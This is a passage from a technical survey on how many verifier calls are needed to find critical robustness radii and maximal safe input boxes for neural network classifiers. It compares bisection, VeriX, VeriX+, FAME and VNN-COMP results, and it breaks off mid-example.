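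Bisection works for balls and for any other family of regions controlled by one number t, as long as the region for a larger t contains the region for a smaller one. Papamichail and colleagues, for instance, use logarithmic searches for intervals that are symmetric around the input.

*Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to a prototype network from Airbus. The network classifies a 32-by-32 greyscale image taken from a taxiing aircraft as showing an aircraft, a vehicle, a person or none of these. A brightness change adds the same amount to every pixel, while a contrast change multiplies every pixel's difference from a fixed grey level by the same factor. Allowing a larger maximum change of either kind only adds images to the region, so a region that is safe at one maximum is safe at every smaller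 one. To let the verifier Marabou check these regions, Elboher and colleagues added an input layer in which a single number controls the change to all 1,024 pixels.

One experiment tested nine maximum changes in image contrast, from 10% to 90%, on each of 1,145 correctly classified images. Each image has ten possible results, counting the case where even a 10% change is unsafe, so bisection takes three or four calls per image. The experiment used 3,915 calls, or 3.4 per image, and the other 62% of the answers followed from monotonicity. The network was provably robust to a 10% change on 96% of the images and to a 90% change on 21%.

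They also tested brightness changes combined with noise (the usual ℓ∞ ball), using a grid of five noise levels and six brightness levels. Bisecting over brightness separately at each noise level would take up to 15 calls. A better method is to test the lowest remaining brightness change with the highest remaining noise level at each call. If the oracle answers no, that noise level is also unsafe with every larger brightness change, so the search can drop the noise level. If it answers yes, that brightness change is also safe with every lower noise level, so the search can drop the brightness change. Each call removes a row or a column of the grid, so ten calls are always enough.

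The counting argument shows that this is close to the best possible. The boundary between safe and unsafe combinations is a staircase, and a five-by-six grid has 462 possible staircases, so any yes/no method needs at least nine calls in the worst case. Bisecting each row is better on a very long, narrow grid. With two rows of 1,000 combinations, bisection takes 20 calls, while removing one row or column at a time can take 1,001.

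In practice, Elboher and colleagues needed 13,231 calls for the 1,097 images whose analysis finished within 80 hours, or about 12 per image. This is above the limit of ten, presumably because a call that timed out ruled out no other combinations and started an extra search within its column. The network was much more sensitive to noise than to brightness. It was provably robust to a brightness change of 0.5, half the full range, on 87% of these images, but to noise of 0.05 on only 21%.

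The parameter can also be a confidence threshold instead of the size of a region around one input. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (Kresse, Yu et al., 2025) studies networks built from logic gates, with the SAT solver Kissat as the oracle. The solver checks whether two similar inputs can receive different classes when the network's confidence in the first is above a threshold κ. In the fairness tests, for example, the two inputs describe people who differ only in a sensitive attribute such as gender. Raising κ leaves fewer inputs to check, so here a larger parameter makes the property easier to satisfy, and bisection searches for the smallest κ with no counterexample pair.

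The search stopped at a tolerance of 0.05, which takes at most five calls if κ can be anywhere between 0 and 1. Finding the exact threshold would not take many more, because confidence in these networks is the winning class's share of the active output gates, which has a limited number of possible values. With two classes and 150 output gates per class, there are at most 11,475 values, so 14 calls would be enough.

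A threshold found in this way can be meaningless if no input reaches it, because the property then holds trivially. Kresse and colleagues therefore checked whether the network could produce a confidence that high. It could in the fairness tests, but in some robustness tests on census data, which allowed larger differences between the two inputs, no input reached the threshold.

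## Why count calls instead of seconds?

A search that makes k calls to a verifier takes a total time of

T = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₖ + overhead,

where tᵢ is the time of the i-th call and the overhead is whatever the search does between calls, such as choosing the next region. For bisection the overhead is negligible, since it only has to compute a midpoint. When Bosman and colleagues searched for critical radii on MNIST networks one call at a time, the average search took 2.7 hours and 12.7 calls, or about 13 minutes per call.

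The total running time of a search is the sum of the times taken by its verifier calls, plus overhead. The number of calls depends on the search algorithm and the answers it receives, while the time per call depends on the verifier, the network and the hardware. A call count measures only the first. The two aren't fully independent, because the search also chooses the regions, and some regions are much harder to verify than others. Still, if the search makes k calls and none takes longer than t, the total time is at most kt plus the overhead, so a bound on k gives a bound on the time for any verifier whose maximum call time is known.

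### Changing the machine or the verifier

Suppose two people run the same bisection on the same network, one with Marabou on a laptop and the other with α,β-CROWN on a large GPU. If both verifiers are complete and always finish, they return the same answer for every region, because SAFE(R) has only one correct answer. The two searches therefore check the same regions in the same order and make the same number of calls, even if one takes a minute and the other a day.

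The number of calls can depend on the machine if calls time out, because a faster machine then gets more answers. Timeouts are also why the MNIST searches averaged 12.7 calls when 8 should have been enough. If a search uses counterexamples, the number can also depend on the verifier, since an unsafe region usually contains many counterexamples and different verifiers may return different ones.

Running times transfer much less well between verifiers than call counts do. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, ran eight complete verifiers on 79 image classifiers, using roughly 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time. One part of the experiment ran five CPU-based verifiers on 2,500 questions about MNIST networks with ReLUs. At least one verifier answered 1,913 of the questions, but only 42 were answered by all five. A time measured with one verifier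 may therefore not even indicate whether another would finish. König also explains that CPU and GPU times are hard to compare because a GPU-based verifier uses the whole GPU for one question, while a CPU-based verifier can work on a separate question on each core, and because GPUs usually cost more to run.

Even a verifier's startup time can distort a comparison in seconds. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, measured startup time by running each competing tool on trivial networks. It was 0.9 seconds for nnenum, 5.6 for α,β-CROWN and 10.9 for ACT. An eight-call bisection that restarts the verifier for every call would spend about 7 seconds on startup with nnenum and 45 with α,β-CROWN.

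The search relies only on the verifier's answers, so it can also switch to a better verifier when one appears. For example, Vibecheck took second place in the 2026 competition, and a bisection designed around Marabou would need the same eight calls with Vibecheck. If the new verifier is ten times faster on every call, the search becomes about ten times faster, and the analysis of k stays the same.

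Swapping verifiers takes some work. The competition uses a common file format for questions, VNN-LIB, but its first version had no well-defined syntax, and tools accepted slightly different variants. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and ready-made parsers. Tools also differ in which networks they can handle, which is presumably one reason some entered only 11 of the competition's benchmarks and others as many as 25.

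### Logarithmic and polynomial numbers of calls

Counting questions to a black box is much older than neural network verification. In 1939, Alan Turing described a machine with an oracle to study what a computer could do if it could get the answer to some unsolvable problem in one step. In the 1970s, Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin used oracle calls to measure how much work convex optimisation takes, that is, finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Their oracle takes a point and returns the function's value and slope there. With one variable, the sign of the slope shows which side the minimum is on, so a method can halve the search interval with each call. With d variables, the number of calls the best methods need is roughly proportional to d times the number of digits of accuracy. This number doesn't depend on how long each evaluation of the function takes.

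In complexity theory, the number of oracle calls distinguishes between NP-hard problems. *The Complexity of Optimization Problems* (Krentel, 1988) classifies optimisation problems by how many calls they need to an oracle for SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by some assignment of its variables. *Bounded Queries, Approximations and the Boolean Hierarchy* (Chang, 1999) gives two of the main examples. Finding the size of the largest clique in a graph with n nodes takes a number of calls proportional to log n, while finding the length of the shortest tour that visits every node takes a number polynomial in n.

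Both algorithms use bisection. SAT is NP-complete, so a program can translate a question like "does this graph have a clique of at least 50 nodes?" into a formula and pass it to the oracle. A graph with 1,024 nodes has 1,024 possible clique sizes, so bisection finds the largest clique's size in 10 calls. The length of a tour depends on the distances between nodes, which can be very large. Chang allows them to add up to 2ⁿ for n nodes, so with 1,024 nodes bisection may need about 1,024 calls.

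Less precise answers need fewer calls. An algorithm can estimate the size of the largest clique to within a factor of two by finding which of the ranges 1, 2–3, 4–7 and so on contains it. For 1,024 nodes there are 11 such ranges, so four calls are enough. Chang reports that this trade-off is tight in general for cliques, so closer approximations require more calls.

The logarithmic class doesn't seem to depend on how Krentel counted calls. *On restricting the access to an NP-oracle* (1988) shows that very different restrictions on an algorithm's use of the oracle give the same class of yes/no problems. Marques-Silva and Janota state one of these equivalences in *On the Query Complexity of Selecting Few Minimal Sets* (2014). For yes/no problems, a logarithmic number of calls made one after another is as powerful as a polynomial number made all at once. They add that this probably isn't true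 for problems whose answer is a number or a set.

Verification tasks differ in the same way. Papamichail and colleagues find the best symmetric box with a logarithmic number of calls and the smallest enclosing box with a polynomial number. Finding a critical radius can be in either class, depending on how many radii are possible. It takes 8 calls with 256 brightness levels and 64 calls if the radius can be any 64-bit number.

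### Comparing searches by their calls

SAT researchers, like robustness researchers, often need more than one yes-or-no answer from a solver. A typical task is to shorten a list of contradictory constraints until removing any other constraint would make the list consistent. Marques-Silva, Janota and Belov built on work by Bradley and Manna in *Minimal Sets over Monotone Predicates in Boolean Formulae* to show that this and several other tasks are instances of one problem.

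The problem starts with a set of m elements and a predicate, a property that each subset either has or lacks. The predicate must be monotone, meaning that if a subset has the property, so does every subset that contains it. The goal is to find a minimal subset, one that has the property but loses it if any element is removed. In the case of the contradictory constraints, the elements are the constraints, and a subset has the property if its constraints contradict each other, which takes one call to a SAT solver to test.

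Huang and Marques-Silva's explanations fit the same description. The elements are the input features, the property is "fixing these features guarantees the prediction", and testing it takes one call to a verifier. Fixing more features shrinks the region, and any part of a safe region is also safe, so the property is monotone.

Any algorithm for finding minimal sets can search for explanations, and we can compare these algorithms by their number of tests before choosing a verifier. Deletion, the method Huang and Marques-Silva used, is the simplest and tests each element once. QuickXplain splits the elements in half, tests whether it can discard a whole half, and splits again if it can't. Marques-Silva and colleagues' progression algorithm removes one element, then two, then four, until the property no longer holds. It then bisects the last group to find an element it has to keep, and starts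 again by removing one element.

Running the three algorithms by hand on eight features gives these counts:

| Algorithm | Calls if only the sixth feature is needed | Calls if all eight are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 8 | 8 |
| QuickXplain | 5 | 14 |
| Progression | 7 | 8 |

The differences grow with the number of features. With 1,024 features of which one is needed, deletion makes 1,024 calls and QuickXplain at most 20. If all 1,024 are needed, QuickXplain makes 2,046. In the worst case, the number of calls that QuickXplain and progression make grows in proportion to k + k log(m/k), where m is the number of features and k is the size of the largest minimal set.

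Despite this bound, QuickXplain performed poorly when Marques-Silva and colleagues used it to shorten lists of contradictory constraints. One reason they give is that most of the constraints an algorithm ends up testing are often needed, as in the right-hand column of the table. Other algorithms also had better shortcuts for settling many constraints without a call. So the worst-case bound was a poor guide here even to the number of calls, regardless of how long each call took. Counting calls on realistic problems is more informative, but it requires running the search.

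### Proving that a search needs its calls

The proof that finding one of N radii takes at least log₂ N yes/no answers assumed nothing about the verifier and relied on no conjecture. A similar proof about time would be far harder, because showing that no verifier can answer SAFE in polynomial time would prove that P ≠ NP, an open problem. Researchers can prove lower bounds on time by assuming a conjecture, as Froese and colleagues did with the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but such a bound loses its support if the conjecture turns out to be false.

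The log₂ N bound applies only to methods that learn about the network through yes/no calls. In the two-feature example, raising both features by ε adds 3ε to z₁ + 2z₂, which starts at 15 and can reach 24 before the class changes, so we can compute the critical radius as (24 − 15)/3 = 3 without any calls. Nobody knows how to compute the radius directly and efficiently for large networks in general, but the bound doesn't rule it out.

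Other lower bounds assume P ≠ NP but apply even to algorithms that can read the whole problem. Marques-Silva and Janota cite one such bound, that a logarithmic number of calls to a yes/no NP oracle is not enough to find a satisfying assignment for a formula unless P = NP. If an algorithm needed only c log₂ n calls, the answers could form at most nᶜ different sequences. A computer could run the algorithm once for each sequence, with no oracle, and check whether any of the resulting assignments satisfies the formula. This would solve SAT in polynomial time. The same argument applies to finding a counterexample in an unsafe region, because a counterexample is just as easy to check.

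Limited information alone can also force a search to make many calls. In *The Query Complexity of Witness Finding*, Kawachi, Rossman and Watanabe (2016) studied algorithms that search for a member of a hidden set of n-bit strings and must fix all their yes/no questions in advance. They proved that, with monotone questions, finding a member with probability above one half takes on the order of n² questions, which matches the best known method. For some other tasks, the number of calls needed is still unknown. When Marques-Silva and Janota wrote in 2014, the exact number needed to shorten a list of contradictory constraints had been an open question for about two decades.

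Learning theorists also count calls when they study how to train a robust classifier. In Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, the learner has labelled examples but doesn't know which changes an attacker can make to an input. It can submit a classifier and a labelled example to a perfect attack oracle, which returns a successful attack if one exists. Montasser and colleagues count the labelled examples and the oracle calls separately.

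A simple algorithm uses an online learner, a program that updates its classifier after each mistake. The algorithm submits the current classifier to the oracle with each of m training examples in turn, and gives every successful attack to the online learner as a mistake. It stops after a full pass with no successful attacks. If the online learner never makes more than L mistakes, at most L passes contain a mistake, so m(L + 1) calls are always enough. The smallest L that any online learner can guarantee is called the Littlestone dimension of the class of classifiers.

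The proof of the lower bound uses classifiers that label everything up to some cut-off as positive and everything beyond it as negative. For n possible cut-offs, it constructs n different sets of allowed changes, one of which is chosen at random. Even a learner that knows the distribution of the examples has to work out which set was chosen, and this takes at least ½ log₂(n − 1) calls, which is 5 for n = 1,025. The Littlestone dimension of these classifiers is about log₂ n, so the number of calls has to grow at least in proportion to it.

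The result for an arbitrary class of classifiers is much weaker, because the proved minimum number of calls grows only like log log L, far below the upper bound. Montasser and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect attack oracle is generally intractable, even for simple sets of changes. The call counts therefore show how much a learner could achieve with such an oracle, but don't provide a practical way to train networks.

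### What VNN-COMP measures

In VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, each problem consists of a network, a property to check and a time limit. In the 2026 edition, a tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earned nothing for running out of time, and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. There was no bonus for speed. Ladner and colleagues scaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark received 100, which gave a benchmark with 60 problems the same weight as one with 1,080.

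Time limits only make sense on comparable machines, so the teams chose from three similarly priced types of cloud computer, two with a GPU and one with more CPU cores. The organisers also adjusted the limits for each tool's start-up time. α,β-CROWN came first in the main track with 3,164 problems solved, followed by Vibecheck with 3,108 and PyRAT with 2,679.

A search algorithm would treat each of these problems as a single oracle call. The competition therefore tests how well verifiers such as α,β-CROWN and PyRAT answer questions that someone else has chosen, but it can't show whether bisection is better than trying radii in order. Call counts can compare those two searches, but not the verifiers. Anyone computing critical radii has to choose both a search and a verifier, so both kinds of evidence are useful.

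A competition score is only a rough guide to how long a search will take. One benchmark, which tests small text classifiers, allows 20 seconds per problem. A verifier that answers every problem in 1 second would get the same score on it as one that always takes 19 seconds. A search that makes 30 similar calls would take 30 seconds with the faster verifier and nine and a half minutes with the slower one.

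König also criticises the rankings because a total score doesn't show which problems a tool solved. In the 2022 edition, the verifiers nnenum and PeregriNN both did well on fully connected networks, but each solved many problems that the other didn't. Developers could also tune their tools to the benchmarks in advance, whereas most users probably run a verifier with its default settings. For a particular network, it may be worth trying a few typical calls with several verifiers before starting a long search.

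### Does a price of one per call hide the hard part?

An obvious objection to counting calls is that each call counts as one unit, even though answering it is NP-hard. A search could need only eight calls and still take longer than a lifetime.

Finding the critical radius r, by any method, is at least as hard as answering the hardest SAFE question about a ball around x, because anyone who knows r can answer every such question by comparing the ball's radius with r. It isn't much harder, since bisection over 256 possible radii takes at most eight times as long as the slowest call. The exponential difficulty is therefore already present in a single call, and the number of calls measures what the search adds to it.

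The objection has more force when an algorithm can use different kinds of queries. Suppose we want to know how many of 1,000 logical formulas are satisfiable. Testing them separately takes 1,000 calls to a SAT solver. Marques-Silva and Janota describe a way to combine them into one long formula, with separate variables for each part. A binary search using the query "can at least s of the parts be true at once?" then finds the number in ten calls. But each of these calls involves a formula about 1,000 times as long, and the solving time could grow by a much larger factor.

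Ten calls could determine how many of 1,000 images have an adversarial example, if each call covered 1,000 copies of the network side by side. This probably wouldn't be faster than 1,000 ordinary calls. Krentel's classes allow such combinations because they only require the questions to stay polynomial in length. Call counts for verification are more meaningful if each call is limited to one region of the same network, although even then some regions take far longer than others.

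## How many calls does it take to find a box that cannot be enlarged?

The critical radius is a single number for all features, so the most sensitive feature limits it. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2023) uses a classifier that grades students on a quiz, an exam, homework and an optional project, each marked out of 10. The final score is the higher of the project mark and 0.3 × quiz + 0.6 × exam + 0.1 × homework, and a score of at least 7 but below 9 earns a B. A student with 5 in the quiz, 10 in the exam, 5 in the homework and 8 in the project scores 8 either way and gets a B.

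If the project mark rises by 1, the grade becomes an A, so a ball around these marks is safe only if its radius is below 1. A box can give each mark its own range. Izza and colleagues' box allows any quiz mark from 0 to 6.6, any project mark from 7 to 8.8, and any exam or homework mark. The grade is B everywhere in this box, so the exam mark makes no difference as long as the quiz and project marks stay in range, which the radius doesn't show.

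### Moving one face at a time

A box with n features has 2n faces, a lower and an upper limit for each feature. A greedy algorithm finds a maximal box by settling the faces one by one and never going back:

1. Start with the box that contains only x.
2. Pick an unsettled face. Keep all the other faces where they are and bisect to find the furthest position at which the box is still safe.
3. Move the face there, and return to step 2 until no unsettled face is left.

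Bisection works in step 2 because moving a single face outwards produces nested boxes, and safety is monotone.

In the two-feature example, an input is blue when z₁ + 2z₂ ≤ 24, and x is (5, 5). Suppose the algorithm raises the upper limit of z₁ first. Because z₂ is still 5, that limit can go up to 14. The upper limit of z₂ then has to stay at 5, because 14 + 2 × 5 is already 24. Both lower limits go down to 0, and the result is a 14-by-5 box.

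One pass over the faces is enough to make the box maximal. Any larger box B extends past the final box on at least one face. When the algorithm settled that face, the oracle found a counterexample in the box with the face one position further out. The other faces have only moved outwards since then, so B contains that counterexample and is unsafe. For continuous features, bisection stops at a tolerance τ, and the proof then shows that no face can move outwards by τ or more. The same proof works if the algorithm starts from any other safe box around x.

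### Counting the calls for an image

Take an MNIST image, with 784 pixels and 256 brightness levels, and a pixel with brightness v. The pixel's lower limit can be any level from 0 to v, which makes v + 1 positions. Its upper limit can be any level from v to 255, which makes 256 − v. Bisecting both takes

⌈log₂(v + 1)⌉ + ⌈log₂(256 − v)⌉

calls. For a mid-grey pixel with v = 128, this is 8 + 7 = 15. No pixel takes 16, because both limits would then need more than 128 positions, and together they have only 257. A black pixel takes 8, since its lower limit has nowhere to go.

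The whole image therefore takes at most 784 × 15 = 11,760 calls, compared with 8 for the critical radius. Black pixels reduce this maximum, so an image with 600 of them takes at most 7,560 calls. When Bosman and colleagues searched for critical radii on MNIST networks, a call took about 13 minutes on average. At that rate, 11,760 calls in a row would take 106 days, although the early calls would probably be faster because few pixels can vary in them.

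No yes/no search could save many calls over the greedy algorithm in the worst case. If the safe inputs themselves form a box, that box is the only maximal one, so the search has to identify it exactly. When every pixel has v = 128, each has 129 × 128 = 16,512 possible intervals, and the image has 16,512⁷⁸⁴ possible boxes. By the same counting argument as for radii, distinguishing between them takes at least 784 × log₂ 16,512 calls, which rounds up to 10,985. The greedy algorithm is within about 7% of this minimum. A box takes many more calls than a radius because it consists of 1,568 numbers instead of one.

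### The order of the faces changes the box

Let x be at the origin, with both features at their lowest possible value, and let the safe inputs be the L-shaped union of [0, 10] × [0, 1] and [0, 3] × [0, 3]. If the algorithm extends the first feature first, that feature reaches 10, and the second can then reach only 1. If it extends the second feature first, both features reach 3. The resulting 10-by-1 and 3-by-3 boxes are both maximal.

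The L-shape also shows why the algorithm can't bisect each face separately, starting from x, and combine the results. The first feature alone can go to 10 and the second alone can go to 3, but the 10-by-3 box contains unsafe points such as (10, 3).

A maximal box can leave out part of the critical ball. The critical radius here is 3, but in the 10-by-1 box the second feature can rise by only 1. Finding the critical radius first and growing the box from the critical ball avoids this, but takes 8 extra calls for an image with 256 brightness levels. In the two-feature example, growing from x gives either the 14-by-5 box or a 5-by-9.5 box, depending on the order. Growing from the ball of radius 3 gives the square from 0 to 8 in any order.

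Some of these boxes are better than others, by volume or by the length of their shortest side, but when a box has 1,568 faces, its faces can be ordered in far too many ways to try them all.

### Boxes as a lattice

In their work on interval certifications, Papamichail and colleagues treat the search for a safe box as a walk through a lattice. A lattice is an ordered collection in which any two members have a smallest member above both and a largest member below both. The boxes around x form a lattice when "above" means "contains". The box that contains only x is at the bottom and the whole input space is at the top. For the 10-by-1 and 3-by-3 boxes, the smallest box above both is 10 by 3 and the largest box below both is 3 by 1.

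A safe box is maximal if every step up from it in the lattice is unsafe. Papamichail and colleagues define operators that move from one box in the lattice to another, and a verifier checks the boxes along the way. Their refine-and-verify loop is guaranteed to end in a maximal box or, if the goal is an enclosing box, in one that cannot shrink. They implemented the loop in a system called ParallelepipedoNN. If the boxes must be balls, the lattice reduces to a single chain, which bisection can search.

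If each step moves one limit by one brightness level, a path from the bottom to the top of the full lattice for a 784-pixel image has 784 × 255 = 199,920 steps. A search that tested every step could need that many calls, while bisection skips most of the steps and never needs more than 11,760 calls.

### Fixed or free

The number of calls falls sharply if each feature has only two possible intervals, as in Huang and Marques-Silva's explanations, where each feature is either fixed or free to vary. Their deletion algorithm scans the features one at a time and would take 784 calls for an MNIST image.

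*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) developed the approach for any model that a set of constraints can represent, given an oracle that answers questions about those constraints. *VeriX* (2022) applied the scan to image classifiers. On MNIST, where each free pixel could change by 5% of the brightness range, the explanations fixed 181 pixels on average and took 175 seconds each. The paper also tested 100 MNIST explanations from Anchors, a popular method that gives no guarantee, and only 37 remained valid under 1,000 perturbations per image.

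A feature that can't be entirely free may still be able to vary within a range. Izza and colleagues therefore start from a fixed-or-free explanation and widen only the fixed features. In the grades example, four calls show that the quiz and project marks have to be fixed and the other two can be free. The search then moves the limits of the two fixed marks outwards in steps of 0.2, which takes 45 more calls and gives the ranges from 0 to 6.6 and from 7 to 8.8. Bisecting over the same positions would take 20 calls instead of 45. Bisection doesn't apply to a feature with no natural order, such as the colour of a car, so the search tests each alternative value separately.

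Larger steps save calls but can give a smaller box. With steps of 1, the search makes only 10 calls, but the quiz mark stops at 6 and the project mark at 8, because the next step overshoots the true limit. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) describes this problem and avoids it by using optimisation to find the limit directly, which requires an oracle that can return a number. Izza and colleagues studied simpler models than neural networks, such as tree ensembles, for which each call usually takes much less computation.

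### Testing pixels in batches

*Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces VeriX+, a successor to VeriX that can free many pixels with one call. It splits the list of pixels in half and tests whether the whole first half can be freed. If so, it frees that half and tests the second half in the same way. If a half fails, the search splits it again, down to single pixels if necessary. The explanation is the same as a linear scan would give, because the search goes through the pixels in the same order.

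The search needs only two calls if every pixel can be free. It takes 1,295 calls for 784 pixels if every pixel has to be fixed, because all the calls on larger batches are wasted, while deletion takes 784. For eight features, the search takes 7 calls if only the sixth has to be fixed and 11 if all eight do, while deletion takes 8 in both cases. Wu and colleagues also adapted QuickXplain, which takes between 10 and 1,566 calls for 784 pixels.

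Splitting works best when the pixels that can be freed are next to each other in the list, so VeriX+ starts with the pixels that seem to matter least. Suppose an explanation fixes 106 of the 784 pixels, about the average for one of the MNIST networks. If those 106 were all at the end of the list, the search would take 188 calls. Using bisection to then widen each fixed pixel's range by up to 12 brightness levels in either direction would take at most 8 calls per pixel. Finding the box would therefore take at most 1,036 calls, compared with up to 6,272 for bisecting every face within the same limits.

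According to Wu and colleagues, an earlier method based on bisection always made more calls than there were features, because it went back to the start of the list after each feature it had to fix.

Wu and colleagues measured the time per explanation, with Marabou as the verifier, but did not report call counts. The table gives their averages for the pixel order used in VeriX. The number of fixed pixels applies only to the linear scan and the splitting search, because QuickXplain can end with a different set.

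| Network | Fixed pixels | Linear scan (seconds) | Splitting search (seconds) | QuickXplain (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 187 of 784 | 81 | 30 | 32 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 106 of 784 | 399 | 46 | 52 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 529 of 1,024 | 488 | 234 | 287 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 569 of 1,024 | 1,313 | 394 | 466 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 589 of 1,024 | 358 | 292 | 384 |
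| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 665 of 1,024 | 1,034 | 448 | 568 |

Fewer calls can't explain all of these time savings. A splitting search that ends with f fixed pixels makes at least 1.5f − 1 calls, however the pixels are arranged. For the convolutional CIFAR-10 network, that is at least 996 calls on average, compared with 1,024 for the linear scan, so the number of calls fell by at most 3% while the time fell by 57%.

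A likely reason is that a yes takes more work than a no. These networks have ten classes, and VeriX+ runs Marabou separately for each of the nine classes other than the predicted one. It needs all nine runs to return a yes, but it can return a no as soon as one run shows that another class can outscore the predicted one. The linear scan gets a yes for every pixel it frees, about 359 per image for this network, while the splitting search can free a whole batch of pixels with one yes.

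VeriX+ also tests the rival classes with the highest scores first, so that a "no" answer comes sooner. This alone cut the time for the linear scan on the same network from 1,617 seconds to the 1,034 in the table, without changing the number of calls.

The order in which pixels are checked affects the explanation as well as the running time. VeriX ranked pixels by how much the network's confidence changed when it deleted or inverted each one. VeriX+ instead ranks them by computing how far the predicted class's score could fall if that pixel alone varied within its allowed range. For the convolutional traffic-sign network, the new order cut the average number of fixed pixels from 569 to 356 and the time of the splitting search from 394 to 251 seconds. For the convolutional MNIST network, the number of fixed pixels fell only from 106 to 101. Wu and colleagues suspect that the MNIST explanations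 were already close to the smallest possible.

Batches are less useful when most of them fail, so the FaVeX algorithm from De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban switches between batches and single features as it runs.

### Freeing many pixels with one bound

Two features can each be safe to free separately but not together, as with the two sides of the L-shape. But if freeing a feature in addition to those already free produces a counterexample, that feature has to stay fixed whatever else is freed later. A search can therefore run many of these tests in parallel and fix every feature that fails. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) describes this asymmetry and presents a method that can also free many features at once, using a verifier that returns more than a yes or no answer.

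The method, also called FAME, uses an incomplete verifier to compute a budget for each rival class and the most of that budget that freeing each feature could use up. Any set of features whose total stays within every budget is safe to free together. In one of the paper's examples, two rival classes have budgets of 10 and 20. Freeing the three features could use up at most 2, 7 and 3 of the first budget and 8, 4 and 3 of the second. All three together could use up 12 of the first budget, which is too much, but any two of them fit. FAME adds features one at a time, starting with those that use the smallest share of any budget, so it frees the third and then the first.

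These costs are too pessimistic when many pixels can vary at once. FAME therefore limits how many can vary, frees a batch, recomputes the costs and repeats. When it can free no more batches, it tests the remaining pixels one by one and goes back to the start of the list after each success. This stage can take up to n(n + 1)/2 calls to the incomplete verifier, which is 307,720 for 784 pixels. Boumazouza and colleagues write that the number is usually much closer to n, but they report no measured counts. With a complete verifier, a single pass would be enough.

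They compared FAME with VeriX+ on four of the same networks, again measuring time. A third version runs FAME first and then uses VeriX+ to test whether any of the remaining pixels can be freed.

| Network | VeriX+ | FAME | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 fixed, 14 s | 225 fixed, 9 s | 224 fixed, 14 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 fixed, 57 s | 122 fixed, 6 s | 114 fixed, 34 s |
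| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 fixed, 56 s | 333 fixed, 5 s | 333 fixed, 9 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 fixed, 185 s | 322 fixed, 7 s | 322 fixed, 138 s |

FAME was faster on all four networks, by a factor of 25 on the last, and fixed fewer pixels on three of them. Its explanations are minimal only relative to its own loose bounds, so running VeriX+ afterwards may still free more pixels. On the convolutional traffic-sign network, this extra check took about 130 seconds per image and left the average number of fixed pixels unchanged. The numbers for VeriX+ don't match those of Wu and colleagues, who reported about 180 fixed pixels for the fully connected MNIST network with the same pixel order and the same allowed change. Therefore, only comparisons within each paper are reliable.

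Boumazouza and colleagues also tried a deeper CIFAR-10 network, ResNet-2B, on which VeriX+ with Marabou consistently ran out of time or memory. FAME's repeated batches freed an average of 476 of the 1,024 pixels in about 32 minutes per image on a large GPU. A single round of batch freeing, without recomputing the costs, freed fewer than six. The paper reports an average of 241 free pixels for the full method. Its last stage can only free more pixels, so the averages of 241 and 476 presumably cover different images.

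## Can oracle calls find the best box?

The greedy algorithm can end in many different maximal boxes, and which of them is best depends on the measure. Of the 10-by-1 and 3-by-3 boxes in the L-shape, the first has the larger volume, 10 to 9, and the second has the longer shortest side, 3 to 1. The two-feature example, where inputs are blue when z₁ + 2z₂ ≤ 24 and x is (5, 5), has infinitely many maximal boxes. Four of them score as follows:

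| Maximal box | Area | Shortest side | Distance from x to the nearest face |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 by 5 | 70 | 5 | 0 |
| 12 by 6 | 72 | 6 | 1 |
| 8 by 8 | 64 | 8 | 3 |
| 5 by 9.5 | 47.5 | 5 | 0 |

The last column leaves out faces that lie on the edge of the input space, since the box can't extend past them anyway.

Volume is the product of a box's side lengths, so it can be large even when the box is very narrow in one sensitive feature. If one side shrinks to a tenth of its length and 25 others grow by 10% each, the volume increases. Measuring a box by its shortest side or nearest face instead ignores every feature except the most restricted one.

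A third option is to count how many realistic inputs fall inside the box. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* calls this coverage and compares two ways of growing a box on 12 datasets. Onestep moves each face straight to its furthest safe position, so the features it widens first can leave little room for the rest. Twostep holds some features back at first. Its boxes covered up to 72.6% more inputs than Onestep's, but took about 56% more computing time. Neither method guarantees the best coverage.

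### Scoring a box by its nearest face

Papamichail and colleagues use a measure called the apothem in *Are Safety Guarantees in Neural Networks Safe?*. The apothem of a regular polygon is the distance from its centre to its sides. The natural counterpart for a box around x is the distance from x to the nearest face.

Oracle calls work well for this measure, the distance from x to the nearest face of the box, because that distance is at least ε exactly when the box contains the ball of radius ε around x. The best possible score is therefore the critical radius, and any maximal box grown from the critical ball achieves it.

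Papamichail and colleagues find an apothem-optimal box using a number of calls that grows linearly with the diameter of the input space, the largest distance between two inputs. For MNIST images, the diameter is 255 if distance means the largest difference in any pixel, and 199,920 if it means the sum of the differences across all pixels. Both are far smaller than the number of possible boxes. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale clothing images, they report that the shortest side of their boxes was at least twice as long as that of the boxes used for comparison.

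### Why the largest volume is out of reach

The same paper reports that no oracle-based algorithm is volume-optimal, even with unlimited calls. This can't apply to an algorithm that also has unlimited time and a finite input space, because it could test every box and keep the largest safe one. The result must therefore depend either on limited time or on features with infinitely many possible values.

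This small example shows how the number of calls can become very large, though it is not the paper's proof. Suppose an input has 20 features, each 0 or 1, and x is all zeros. A box around x leaves some features free and fixes the others at 0. A box with k free features contains 2ᵏ inputs, and we can use that number as its volume. Now suppose every input with exactly ten 1s is unsafe, except possibly one, and all other inputs are safe.

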